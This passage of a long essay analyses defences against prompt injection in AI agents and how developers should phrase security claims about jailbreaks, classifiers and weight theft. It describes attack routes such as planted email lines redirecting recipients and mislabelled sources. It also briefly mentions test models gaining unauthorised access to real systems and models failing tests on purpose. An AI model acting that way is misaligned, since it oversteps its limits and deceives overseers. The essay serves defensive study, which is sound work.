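The stranger cannot add a line that sends the contract, because the planning model wrote the program before anything opened the email. But a fixed plan isn't enough by itself. Helen might ask the assistant to send the contract to the client at the address in an email thread that the stranger can write to. A planted line may then cause the second model to return the stranger's address, even though every step is one that Helen asked for. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) studies attacks of this kind, which change a recipient or an amount inside a legitimate action. CaMeL's labels are meant to catch them. The address is labelled as coming from outside, so the policy can refuse to send a contract there or ask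 Helen first.

The standard test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 36 attacker goals. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports tests in which CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

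*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks instead of reusing AgentDojo's, still reports that a small percentage of attacks succeed against CaMeL. These successes don't necessarily mean that an attacker rewrote a plan, because such benchmarks can also count harm outside a system's guarantees.

### What FIDES adds

CaMeL is harder to use when the right action depends on an email's contents. Suppose Helen asks the assistant to read her three latest emails and, if one contains a meeting request, to add the meeting to her calendar. Nobody can fix every step in advance, because the assistant has to read the emails to find out whether there is a request.

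*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that handles such tasks with information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and where it may go. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The first marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The second lists who may read it. If Helen, Tom and Ana may read the price list, but only Helen and Tom may read the contract, then only Helen and Tom may read a summary of both.

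The program checks these labels against two main rules before each tool call. The first allows the assistant to take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any detail the policy marks as critical, came from trusted data. The second allows it to send information only to people on the reader list. Designers can apply either rule or both to a tool. The second rule would keep the contract from the stranger even if the planning model had acted on the hidden line.

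FIDES hides data from the planning model only when seeing it would reduce the trust in that model's decisions. For Helen's meeting, it stores the text of the emails out of sight and has an isolated model check whether they contain a request. The isolated model can answer only yes or no. If the planning model sees a yes, it has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants, which go to the calendar tool without the planning model reading them.

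A malicious email can therefore change a "no" into a "yes" or invent a meeting, but it can't introduce a new kind of action. Strictly, the yes-or-no answer breaks the rule about trusted decisions. Costa and colleagues propose relaxing the rule for such answers because a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. That is reasonable, but the designer still has to consider what the permitted action does. If the calendar tool emails an invitation to every participant, the stranger can choose who receives a message from Helen's account.

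In AgentDojo, one fixed type of attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, after the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. It succeeded 21 times against FIDES with the policy checks off and never with them on. The checks also stopped every attack on the basic agent. What FIDES offers over a basic agent with checks is that it gets more done:

| Tasks completed, with no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
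|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On average, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent with checks and 84% for the basic agent without them. These results are for GPT-4o, an old model that often confused the names of the stored data. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's score in travel rose from 41% to 68%. The version tested did not force answers into a yes-or-no form, because few of the tasks needed it, so we can learn little from these results about the feature that would help with Helen's meeting.

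### Counting the interruptions

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the fall from 84% to 50% is an unfair comparison, because it sets a secure agent working alone against an undefended agent that nobody would allow to work alone. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask for the user's approval before actions that could do damage. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also work at Microsoft, therefore measure autonomy by the number of approvals an agent needs over all the tasks it completes, and by the share of tasks it completes with none.

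They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia's planning model knows the policies, so it can avoid steps that would require an approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a trusted colleague emails Helen a list of ten jobs, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The results below are for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

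| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Basic agent that asks only when a label check fails | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59% |

Adding label checks to the basic agent cut the approvals it needed by a third, and it completed the same tasks. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73% against 76%.

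The researchers assumed that the user would approve every action in a successful task, and they counted only approvals needed for security. Helen may still want to look at important messages before they go, because a label check can only confirm that no stranger influenced them. It can't detect mistakes, such as the model misunderstanding her and sending Tom the wrong file.

### What the checks leave open

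Even if every check works, the summary that Tom receives may be false. The isolated model read the stranger's email, and the hidden line may have been an instruction to leave out a complaint or add a link to a fraudulent website. Tom is likely to trust the summary because it comes from Helen's account. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes another system that blocks unauthorised actions, explicitly excludes such attacks because they involve no action to block.

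A related harm comes from actions that the task itself authorises. *APEX* (2026), which checks each action against a contract drawn up from the user's request, describes a user who authorises a reply based on an email thread whose content the attacker controls. Both the reply and the use of the thread are authorised, yet the result may still be harmful. For example, the attacker could use the thread to get Helen's assistant to confirm a delivery to the wrong site. *APEX* places this case outside its threat model and attributes the gap to the user's own authorisation, which is accurate but leaves Helen exposed to the harm.

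Dongol's proofs cover leaks but not hijacking, in which a planted instruction makes the agent act without revealing anything, for example by deleting Helen's email. In the calendar example, the agent is secure under the definition even when a planted line makes it send the calendar to someone who never asked for a meeting, a message Helen had not authorised. A developer who cites such a proof to claim that strangers cannot control the agent is therefore claiming more than it establishes.

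Costa and colleagues guarantee that protected data will not flow directly into a message, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If Helen's assistant accepts meetings only when she is free, a stranger who sends 40 requests, one for each hour of the working week, can work out when she is busy that week. Preventing such leaks completely would mean forbidding nearly every outgoing action after the agent has read private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

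All of these systems depend on correct labels. They normally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so if Helen copies a paragraph from the stranger's email into her request, the planning model treats it as her own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that in FIDES's published form, data that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted. A fail-safe default would count it as untrusted, and in a company with dozens of data sources somebody will probably forget to label one.

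Narisetty and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers have tested defences outside the model mostly against fixed attacks, as they once did with filters. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used a weak model and only one type of handwritten attack, and they say the result is consistent with such defences being harder targets but doesn't establish it.

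*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger adaptive test, in which an AI attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The result is encouraging, but the experimenters had planted the secrets, so the code could presumably look for something specific. Helen's program can't do the same for her mailbox, because it has no list of everything she wants to keep private.

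Adaptive testing is as necessary here as it is for filters, but its target is different. CaMeL's planning model never receives a stranger's text, however it is worded, so testing ten thousand variations on the hidden line would reveal little. An attacker who understands the system would look for a mislabelled data source, a policy that allows too much or a user who can be persuaded to paste in malicious text. Some systems, including Progent, also let a language model write the rules, which gives the attacker another model to fool. Testers should spend most of their effort looking for these weaknesses.

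### Whether such agents are too limited

One objection to these systems is that they are secure because they do so little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) document this objection best, in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They reviewed 78 papers and found that benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request describes completely. Real agents often have to act on what they find, for instance by following a configuration file. A defence that keeps outside text away from the planning model scores well on these benchmarks but fails at such work. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some that restrict the agent's actions tripled the computation required or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

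FIDES's failures fit this description. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the agent's later decisions untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment.

But part of that limitation comes from the request itself. If Helen tells her assistant to do whatever an email says, she has given the email's author her authority, and no mechanism can decide for her whether the author deserves it. An undefended agent completes the task because it follows anyone's instructions. Prudentia has Helen say whether she trusts the email, which requires one decision from her and leaves the responsibility with the person who can judge.

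When outside text should not affect the choice of action, a defence can leave an agent almost as useful as before, or even more useful. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments or votes on websites that contain planted instructions. The instructions diverted a basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model, partly because it never saw the text that distracted the other agent. These tasks were easy for a system of this kind because they didn't require reading any stranger's post. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think most of an email assistant's tasks are similar, because the choice and order of its actions rarely need to depend on the content of an untrusted email.

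The objection therefore applies most strongly to a general-purpose agent that must follow instructions in whatever it reads, and much less to Helen's assistant. Her firm could let the assistant summarise any email and send the summary to staff without asking, but require her approval before it sends anything to an address taken from an outsider's email. The firm would still want a model that resists planted instructions, because the label checks don't prevent those instructions from making the summaries misleading.

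## What a developer may claim from each kind of defence

The company that sells Helen her assistant could truthfully tell her how much effort its testers spent trying to make the model obey an instruction planted in a stranger's email. It could also truthfully tell her that no email can make the assistant write to an outside address without her approval. The first claim is about how much effort an attack takes, and the second is about a boundary. They need different evidence, and a buyer who confuses them may trust the assistant with the wrong jobs.

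### Two templates

A cost claim has this form:

*Attackers of type A, with budget B, did not succeed in tests of design D as of date T, and we expect a successful attack to cost at least C.*

For a boundary claim, the form is the same as before:

*No attacker in class A can cause E while assumptions S hold.*

For Helen's assistant, the cost claim might read: "As of 1 December 2026, ten professional testers who knew our defences spent $30,000 worth of time without getting the model to obey an instruction planted in an email. We expect a successful attack to cost at least $10,000." The boundary claim might read: "Nobody who can email Helen can make the assistant write to an outside address she has not approved, as long as our program labels every email as untrusted and the assistant has no other way to send data out."

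| | Cost claim | Boundary claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Failed attacks by skilled people who knew the defence, with a record of what they spent | A list of assumptions, an argument or proof that E cannot happen if they hold, and checks that they do hold |
| What refutes it | A repeatable attack that costs less than C | A case of E that someone in class A caused while every listed assumption held |
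| When to retest | Attackers get a better model or a new technique, prices fall, or the tests are some months old | The code, configuration, hardware, keys or people with access change, or research casts doubt on an assumption |
| What a breach obliges the developer to do | Publish the lower figure and decide whether the system is still safe enough | Find the false assumption, restrict use until it is repaired, and tell everyone who relied on the claim |

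The figure for C follows from the failed tests, as it did when 299 failed attempts on the bank's filter supported a bound of $50. If successes come at random, on average once for every C dollars of effort, the chance that B dollars of testing produce no success is

e^(−B/C),

which is 5% when C is about B/3. Failed attacks worth $30,000 therefore support a claim of about $10,000 with 95% confidence, and a developer who wants to claim $1 million must pay for $3 million of failed attacks. There is a little evidence for the assumption of a steady rate. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting about computer assurance, describes an experiment in which students tried to break into a system. Their breaches appeared to follow the distribution that a steady rate produces, with an average of four hours. But students in the 1990s tell us little about experts who attack a modern AI model.

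The developer must also say whose effort C measures. In Anthropic's bounty on its everyday classifiers, the successful tester's 30 hours are a better guide to how long a skilled attacker would need than the total hours for all the testers. The claim must also define in advance what counts as a successful attack. Otherwise, a developer can dismiss every reported jailbreak as too minor.

Security claims often leave out the attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of encryption schemes that derive their keys from biology, examined 24 security claims in 12 studies and found none fully supported, often because the researchers had not said who the attacker was. Some researchers had shown that their output passed tests for randomness, but an attacker might still be able to reproduce output that looks random.

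Errors in boundary claims are more often about scope. One candidate in the competition that produced the AES cipher had a proof of security. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, the proof covered some forms of attack under a particular mathematical model, and other researchers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher with methods outside that model. The proof was still correct, but the term "provable security" had suggested protection against a wider class of attackers than the proof covered.

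Checking the assumptions behind an argument matters as much as the argument itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured a third party's test environment. A routine attempt to reach an outside address from inside the environment would probably have revealed the error, but more study of the model would not have.

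A good repair after a breach leaves the defence relying on fewer assumptions. *The HACMS program*, an account of a project to build software without exploitable bugs, reports that random testing found errors in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, including some in the front end, which the proof did not cover. The developers fixed the front end and then verified it too, so users no longer have to assume it is correct.

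### When a system uses both kinds

Many systems combine the two kinds of defence, and what the developer may claim depends on how an attacker can get past them.

If an attacker must defeat both defences to cause the harm, the boundary claim holds for the whole system, and the cost-raising defence matters only if the boundary fails. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Helen's program mislabels a certain kind of email, and a planted instruction fools the model 20% of the time. If the two failures are independent, a stranger who sends one such email has a 1% chance of extracting the contract. The company can make the boundary claim and add that, if one of its assumptions is false, an attacker still has to fool the model.

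If an attacker can succeed by either of two routes, and a boundary blocks one while the other is only made harder, the developer may make only the cost claim. For example, a company might keep its model's weights on computers with no outside connection while the public uses the model through a website with classifiers. The company could then make a boundary claim that nobody outside can copy the weights. However well it guarded them, its claim that nobody outside can get weapons advice from the model would still be a cost claim, because an attacker can ask the model for that advice and try to get past the classifiers.

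A boundary can also depend on something that only raises the cost of an attack. For example, the Shielded Virtual Machines feature in Windows helps protect a virtual machine's secrets from a malicious administrator, but it depends on administrators being unable to compromise the kernel. Microsoft does not promise that they can't, so by default it does not promise to fix bypasses of the feature either. Similarly, if a boundary depends on an employee refusing bribes, class A should exclude attackers who can afford the bribe.

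### What observation can show

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system to be insecure, but no observation can show it to be secure, because security means that certain things will not happen in the future. Ten years without a successful attack could mean that the system is secure or that the attack has not happened yet.

Herley also concludes that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. To refute the claim that a password must have more than six characters to be secure, a critic would have to produce a secure password of six characters or fewer, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim, because someone might guess the password tomorrow. By contrast,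 a single successful attack refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient.

Proofs do not remove the difficulty, because they start from assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack will reveal that the designer underestimated what an attacker can do, but no observation will ever reveal that the designer overestimated what an attacker can and will do. Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, since a new attack is a reason to add a measure but no event is a reason to drop one. Herley's example is the rule that people should use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random binary digits, which is comparable to memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

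The boundary template passes Herley's test, because a developer who uses it claims that S is sufficient to prevent E. But after any breach, the developer can say that some assumption must have been false and that the claim was therefore true. To prevent this, the developer has to list the assumptions in advance, in a form that somebody else can check. "Provided that our software contains no exploitable flaws" is useless as an assumption, because a breach may be the only sign that it is false.

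The first half of the cost template is a report of past tests, which anyone with the records can check. The second half is a forecast, which an attacker would refute by reliably succeeding for less than C. A single success for less might be luck, since C is an average. The terms must be precise enough for people to tell whether they apply. Herley notes that a condition such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is so elastic that nobody can ever show it has been met.

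Neither template supports the claim that a safeguard is necessary, yet a company policy that lists required controls implies that each one is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to define safety levels by such lists. The company added more than 100 controls when it first activated its stricter security standard in 2025. The current version of the policy (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks for a strong argument that the safeguards are enough. Herley's analysis gives another reason to prefer such an argument, since critics can refute it.

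One reply to Herley is that the same asymmetry affects all of science. Engineers cannot observe that every bridge of a certain design will stand, but they sensibly rely on designs that have passed hard tests. This reply works fairly well for a boundary backed by a proof whose assumptions have been checked. It works less well for a claim that a defence raises the cost of an attack, because an adaptive attacker searches for the defence's weak points, whereas the wind on a bridge does not adapt to the design.

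Herley also offers a partial remedy for claims that a measure improves security, which is to state the condition under which it helps. Lifeboats, for example, make passengers safer only if the ship sinks, so the claim should include that condition. A developer can test a second layer of defence on the same principle, by switching off the first layer and counting how many attacks get past the second. If the count is no lower than with no defence, the second layer has failed the test.

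A third reply is that few decisions require certainty. A bank needs to know whether it can bear its likely losses, and a well-tested figure for C helps with that even though a better attacker may appear. Researchers have not settled how far to rely on such figures. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security research.

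### "The model cannot do this"

A developer can sometimes avoid arguing about safeguards by claiming that its model lacks a dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this an "inability safety case" and distinguishes it from a case that relies on safeguards. The claim "our model cannot help a novice build a weapon" usually means that the developer's testers tried and failed to get such help from a version of the model without safeguards, even though the wording suggests a boundary.

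The result of a capability test depends on how hard the testers tried. Testers can get better performance from a model by having it reason step by step, giving it tools, letting it make many attempts and keeping the best, or training it further on the task. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a tester who runs it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who runs it a hundred times, and can recognise a correct answer, has an 87% chance of getting at least one.

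Anthropic (2026) reproduces on its policy page an October 2024 review that found some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated the models, and it began to track such gaps. The admission is useful because a reader told only that "the model did not reach the threshold" could not have known how hard the testers had tried.

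An inability claim therefore fits the cost template. B is what the testers spent, D is the set of techniques they used, and C is the least an attacker would have to spend to obtain the ability. For the models trained without texts about biological threats, the computing part of C was about $26, the estimated price of training one of them on such texts. "The model does not know this" was roughly true of those models before the extra training, but it did not cover what someone could do with a copy.

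The claim also goes out of date. Someone may find a better way of using the same model, or connect it to a tool that supplies what it lacks. A model might also fail a test on purpose, in which case more attempts would not help, because its failures would not be evidence of inability. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

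Some claims that a model cannot do something rest on a boundary. A model cannot reveal a customer's address, except by guessing, if the address was never in its training data, its prompt or any source it can reach. A model with no tools cannot send an email. These claims hold however cleverly somebody words a request, because they depend on what information and connections the model has, which an engineer can check.

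### A safety case built on attacker effort

A developer cannot decide whether to release a model just from knowing how much effort it takes to break the safeguards. If it takes 40 hours, the risk also depends on how many people would spend 40 hours, how often they would then succeed in causing harm, and how much harm each success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine these quantities for an imaginary AI assistant. Its attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm.

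First, experts write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make. Skilled testers then try to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour. A partial answer counts for less than a full one. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the size of the penalty.

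The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × p,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt and p is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. (In this formula D means damage, not the test design of the cost template.) The full version calculates p from two curves, one for how the chance of success grows with the time spent and one for how much time attackers are willing to spend. The increase in risk due to the assistant, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

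The calculation measures safeguards by the delay they cause. Suppose a novice using an assistant without safeguards would make Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those r requests takes an extra E(r) days, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days in total.

For example, suppose 20 novices a year attempt an attack, each gives up after 100 days, and a success would do $1 billion of damage. With an unguarded assistant, each novice makes two requests a day, and the chance of success grows by 0.02 percentage points a day. Safeguards add a day and a half to each request, so each takes two days. In 100 days, the novice completes 50 requests instead of 200 and gets only as far as a user of the unguarded assistant would in 25 days.

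| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $20 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | $400 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | $100 million |

The uplift is $80 million a year. If the developer has set its limit at $120 million, it may release the assistant.

Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak. About five or six attempts are under way at any time, and each now advances four times as fast. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after 30 days, the year's uplift rises from $80 million to about $105 million. If blocking it takes 60 days, the uplift reaches about $130 million, which is over the limit. The developer's response time is therefore part of the claim. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk passed the limit three months after the safeguards collapsed, so a promise to respond within one month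 was enough.

That promise requires the developer to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues want testers to keep attacking the system after release, and the developer to watch public forums and buy jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice could pay. Automation makes continuous testing easier. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. This is a demanding test, though a state's attackers might do better than both the method and the participants.

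The example shows how a cost claim can support a decision, but the final figure is much less certain than the measured effort. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks. If the number were 60 instead of 20, the uplift would be $240 million. Expert assessment is the only evidence given for many steps in the safety case. Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and still think it better than no model. That seems right, as long as the developer shows how the answer changes with each guess.

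The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A red team could have spent years testing the public product without discovering this. "Every conversation passes through the classifier" is a boundary claim about how the system routes text, much like the requirement that a reference monitor run on every access attempt. Engineers should check it by tracing every route to the model, even though the classifier itself only raises the cost of an attack.

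### What Anthropic says about its safeguards

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says these measures should make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous abilities and "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

The detailed claims are weaker than these phrases. Anthropic's public announcement says that the safeguards are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks, and that the company expects people to discover new ones. The full report says that bounties and other tests revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company found remedies, and it disclaims "total assurance". However, the red-teaming requirement sets no number of hours, level of access or pass mark, so a reader cannot work out C from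 the standard alone.

The security standard lists the attackers it covers, which is good practice. They include criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term is misleading because it is defined by access rather than skill. It includes any employee who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The claim therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

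Anthropic extended the exclusion to all such insiders in the month it activated the standard. It reasoned that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That is a fair reason to prioritise jailbreaks. But someone who reads "most attackers" could easily assume that the excluded attackers are a minor part of the risk, when they may be the most likely to succeed.

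The current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, is more careful, and its wording is right for a defence that makes attacks harder without setting a boundary. For weapons of known types, it recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but adds that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

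Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones. If attackers get better tools, a classifier exactly as good as the original will be easier to defeat, but Anthropic will still have kept its promise. A commitment to a minimum cost of attack, with regular retests, would not have this weakness. The *ExploitGym* results varied greatly with the attacker's model, which is a good reason for such retests.

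Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* states its conclusions in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These terms are more honest than "cannot", but two readers may understand them quite differently, and it is hard to say what would refute them. Readers should also look for harms that a report leaves out. In the review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that the report's core threat models did not include cyberattacks.

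### RAND's levels and other companies' frameworks

For the security of model weights, much of the industry borrows a scale from the research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
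| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level organisations in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable organisations in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A level on this scale is a cost claim with A and B filled in, leaving the developer to supply D and T. Many of the measures RAND recommends are boundaries, such as isolating the computers that hold the weights, but the level describes what the whole system can withstand, including its staff and suppliers.

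Anthropic's recommendations to the industry may have a gap when measured against RAND's scale. Anthropic says developers of AI systems that could automate research should argue that stealing the weights would not make even groups backed by "top-tier states" much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy says this would probably mean security roughly at level 4. But a state that badly wanted such a model would presumably make the theft a top priority, and RAND reserves level 5 for defending against top-priority state operations. Anthropic also says developers should match their security to the strongest plausible attackers that no credible safety regime restrains, which could require more than level 4.

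The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also use RAND's scale. They recommend about level 2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Before a model with such abilities goes on general release, they call for a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can therefore make a cost claim under the framework, as long as the safety case supplies the other numbers.

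OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives examples of claims that safeguards might support. One is that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a model because it refuses harmful tasks and resists jailbreaks. This is worded as a boundary claim, but refusal training can only support a cost claim. A more realistic example is that, even if the model sometimes helps, monitoring will catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. That claim includes a response time, and a developer can test it by having a red team misuse the model and measuring how long detection takes.

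### What the EU and California require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to set a "Security Goal". This goal must specify which attackers their security measures are meant to protect against, including non-state outsiders, insiders and other attackers they expect. In effect, a developer must state A. The code does not distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does, so a developer who excluded every employee with access to the weights would need to justify that exclusion.

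California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the wording of claims more directly. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

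The law does not mention cost claims or boundaries, but the difference could matter in a dispute. Suppose a developer announces that nobody can jailbreak its model, and a user jailbreaks it a month later. The developer could argue that the statement was reasonable if it had tested honestly and explained what it had tested. The statement would be much harder to defend if the developer's own testers had already found a jailbreak, or if it knew that its only evidence was 200 hours of failed attempts. A statement that follows the cost template is safer because it mostly records what the developer did.

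The two kinds of failure can also lead to different duties. A compliance framework from Anthropic classes the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", whether or not anybody uses them. A jailbreak is not itself such an incident, though catastrophic harm resulting from one would be. This makes sense because a developer cannot get back a stolen copy of the weights, whereas it can block a jailbreak.

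### Three claims rewritten

Anthropic's statement that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" could become:

*Professional testers with [budget] and the access of an ordinary employee did not obtain the weights in tests that ended on [date]. We expect a theft by criminals, terrorists or corporate spies to cost at least [amount]. We make no such claim about states that target us, the few groups with similar resources, or employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights.*

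The blanks are deliberate, because Anthropic's report says that outside experts simulate attacks on the company but gives no budget or result from which to estimate C. A developer that cannot fill in the blanks should say only that it intends to stop these attackers, and describe what it has done.

The phrase "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" could become:

*Testers have found a few jailbreaks that might give real help with biological weapons, and we have blocked those we know of. We expect that others exist. As of [date], we expect an expert to need at least [number] hours to find a universal one, and we aim to block each one within days or weeks of discovering it.*

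In this version the developer admits more, and the reader learns more. A government adviser could put the number of hours and the response time into a model like that of Clymer and colleagues, which nobody could do with the word "robust".

The third claim is that real-time classifiers guard Claude Opus 4. Boundary wording suits part of it:

*On [named products], no answer reaches a user without passing through the classifier, provided that our servers have the configuration we checked on [date]. This does not cover [named exceptions], such as approved researchers and contractors. The classifier can make mistakes, and our estimate of the cost of getting past it is [amount].*

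The first sentence is a claim about a boundary, and the last is a claim about the cost of an attack. Writing out the exceptions would have required someone inside the company to ask which conversations the classifier did not check, and that person might have noticed the contractors' chats sooner.

### When a cost claim is enough

For many harms, a cost claim is enough, because the harm grows gradually with the number of successful attacks and the defender learns from each one. If getting an advert for fake medicine past a mail filter costs $50 and earns the sender $10, most senders will give up. The few who continue do limited damage, and the company can adjust its filter the next day.

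A cost claim may also be the best that anyone can offer. No known boundary separates harmful from harmless requests in ordinary language while keeping a model generally useful. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls the guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective" and thinks it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can use open models anyway. He concludes that policy makers should concentrate on the effects of misuse. In the formula a × D × p, this means reducing the damage D or the chance that an attempt succeeds, whichever model the attacker uses. One way to do this is to repair vulnerable software before attackers reach it.

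The case against relying on defences that raise the cost of an attack is strongest when one success would be catastrophic. Theft of a model's weights is an example, because the thief can then run the model indefinitely without safeguards. A quick response does not help if the harm is complete before anyone notices. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests would be enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

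The number of attackers matters too. Suppose a defence is so hard to beat that each attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten independent attackers and 63% with 1,000. A developer could therefore truthfully say that almost every attacker will fail even when a catastrophe is more likely than not.

A boundary can be the worse choice, because its assumptions may be false. If there is a 5% chance that at least one assumption is false and attackers can find out which, the risk may be as high as 5% even with only a few attackers, but more attackers cannot raise it above 5%. On these figures, the cost-raising defence is safer against up to about 50 attackers, and the boundary is safer against more. For a model that anyone in the world can use, the number of possible attackers is large and unknown. The developer of such a model should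 look for a boundary around the worst outcomes, even if that means withholding the most dangerous abilities from the public. If it releases them behind classifiers instead, it should publish its estimate of the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, so that the people who bear the risk can judge it.
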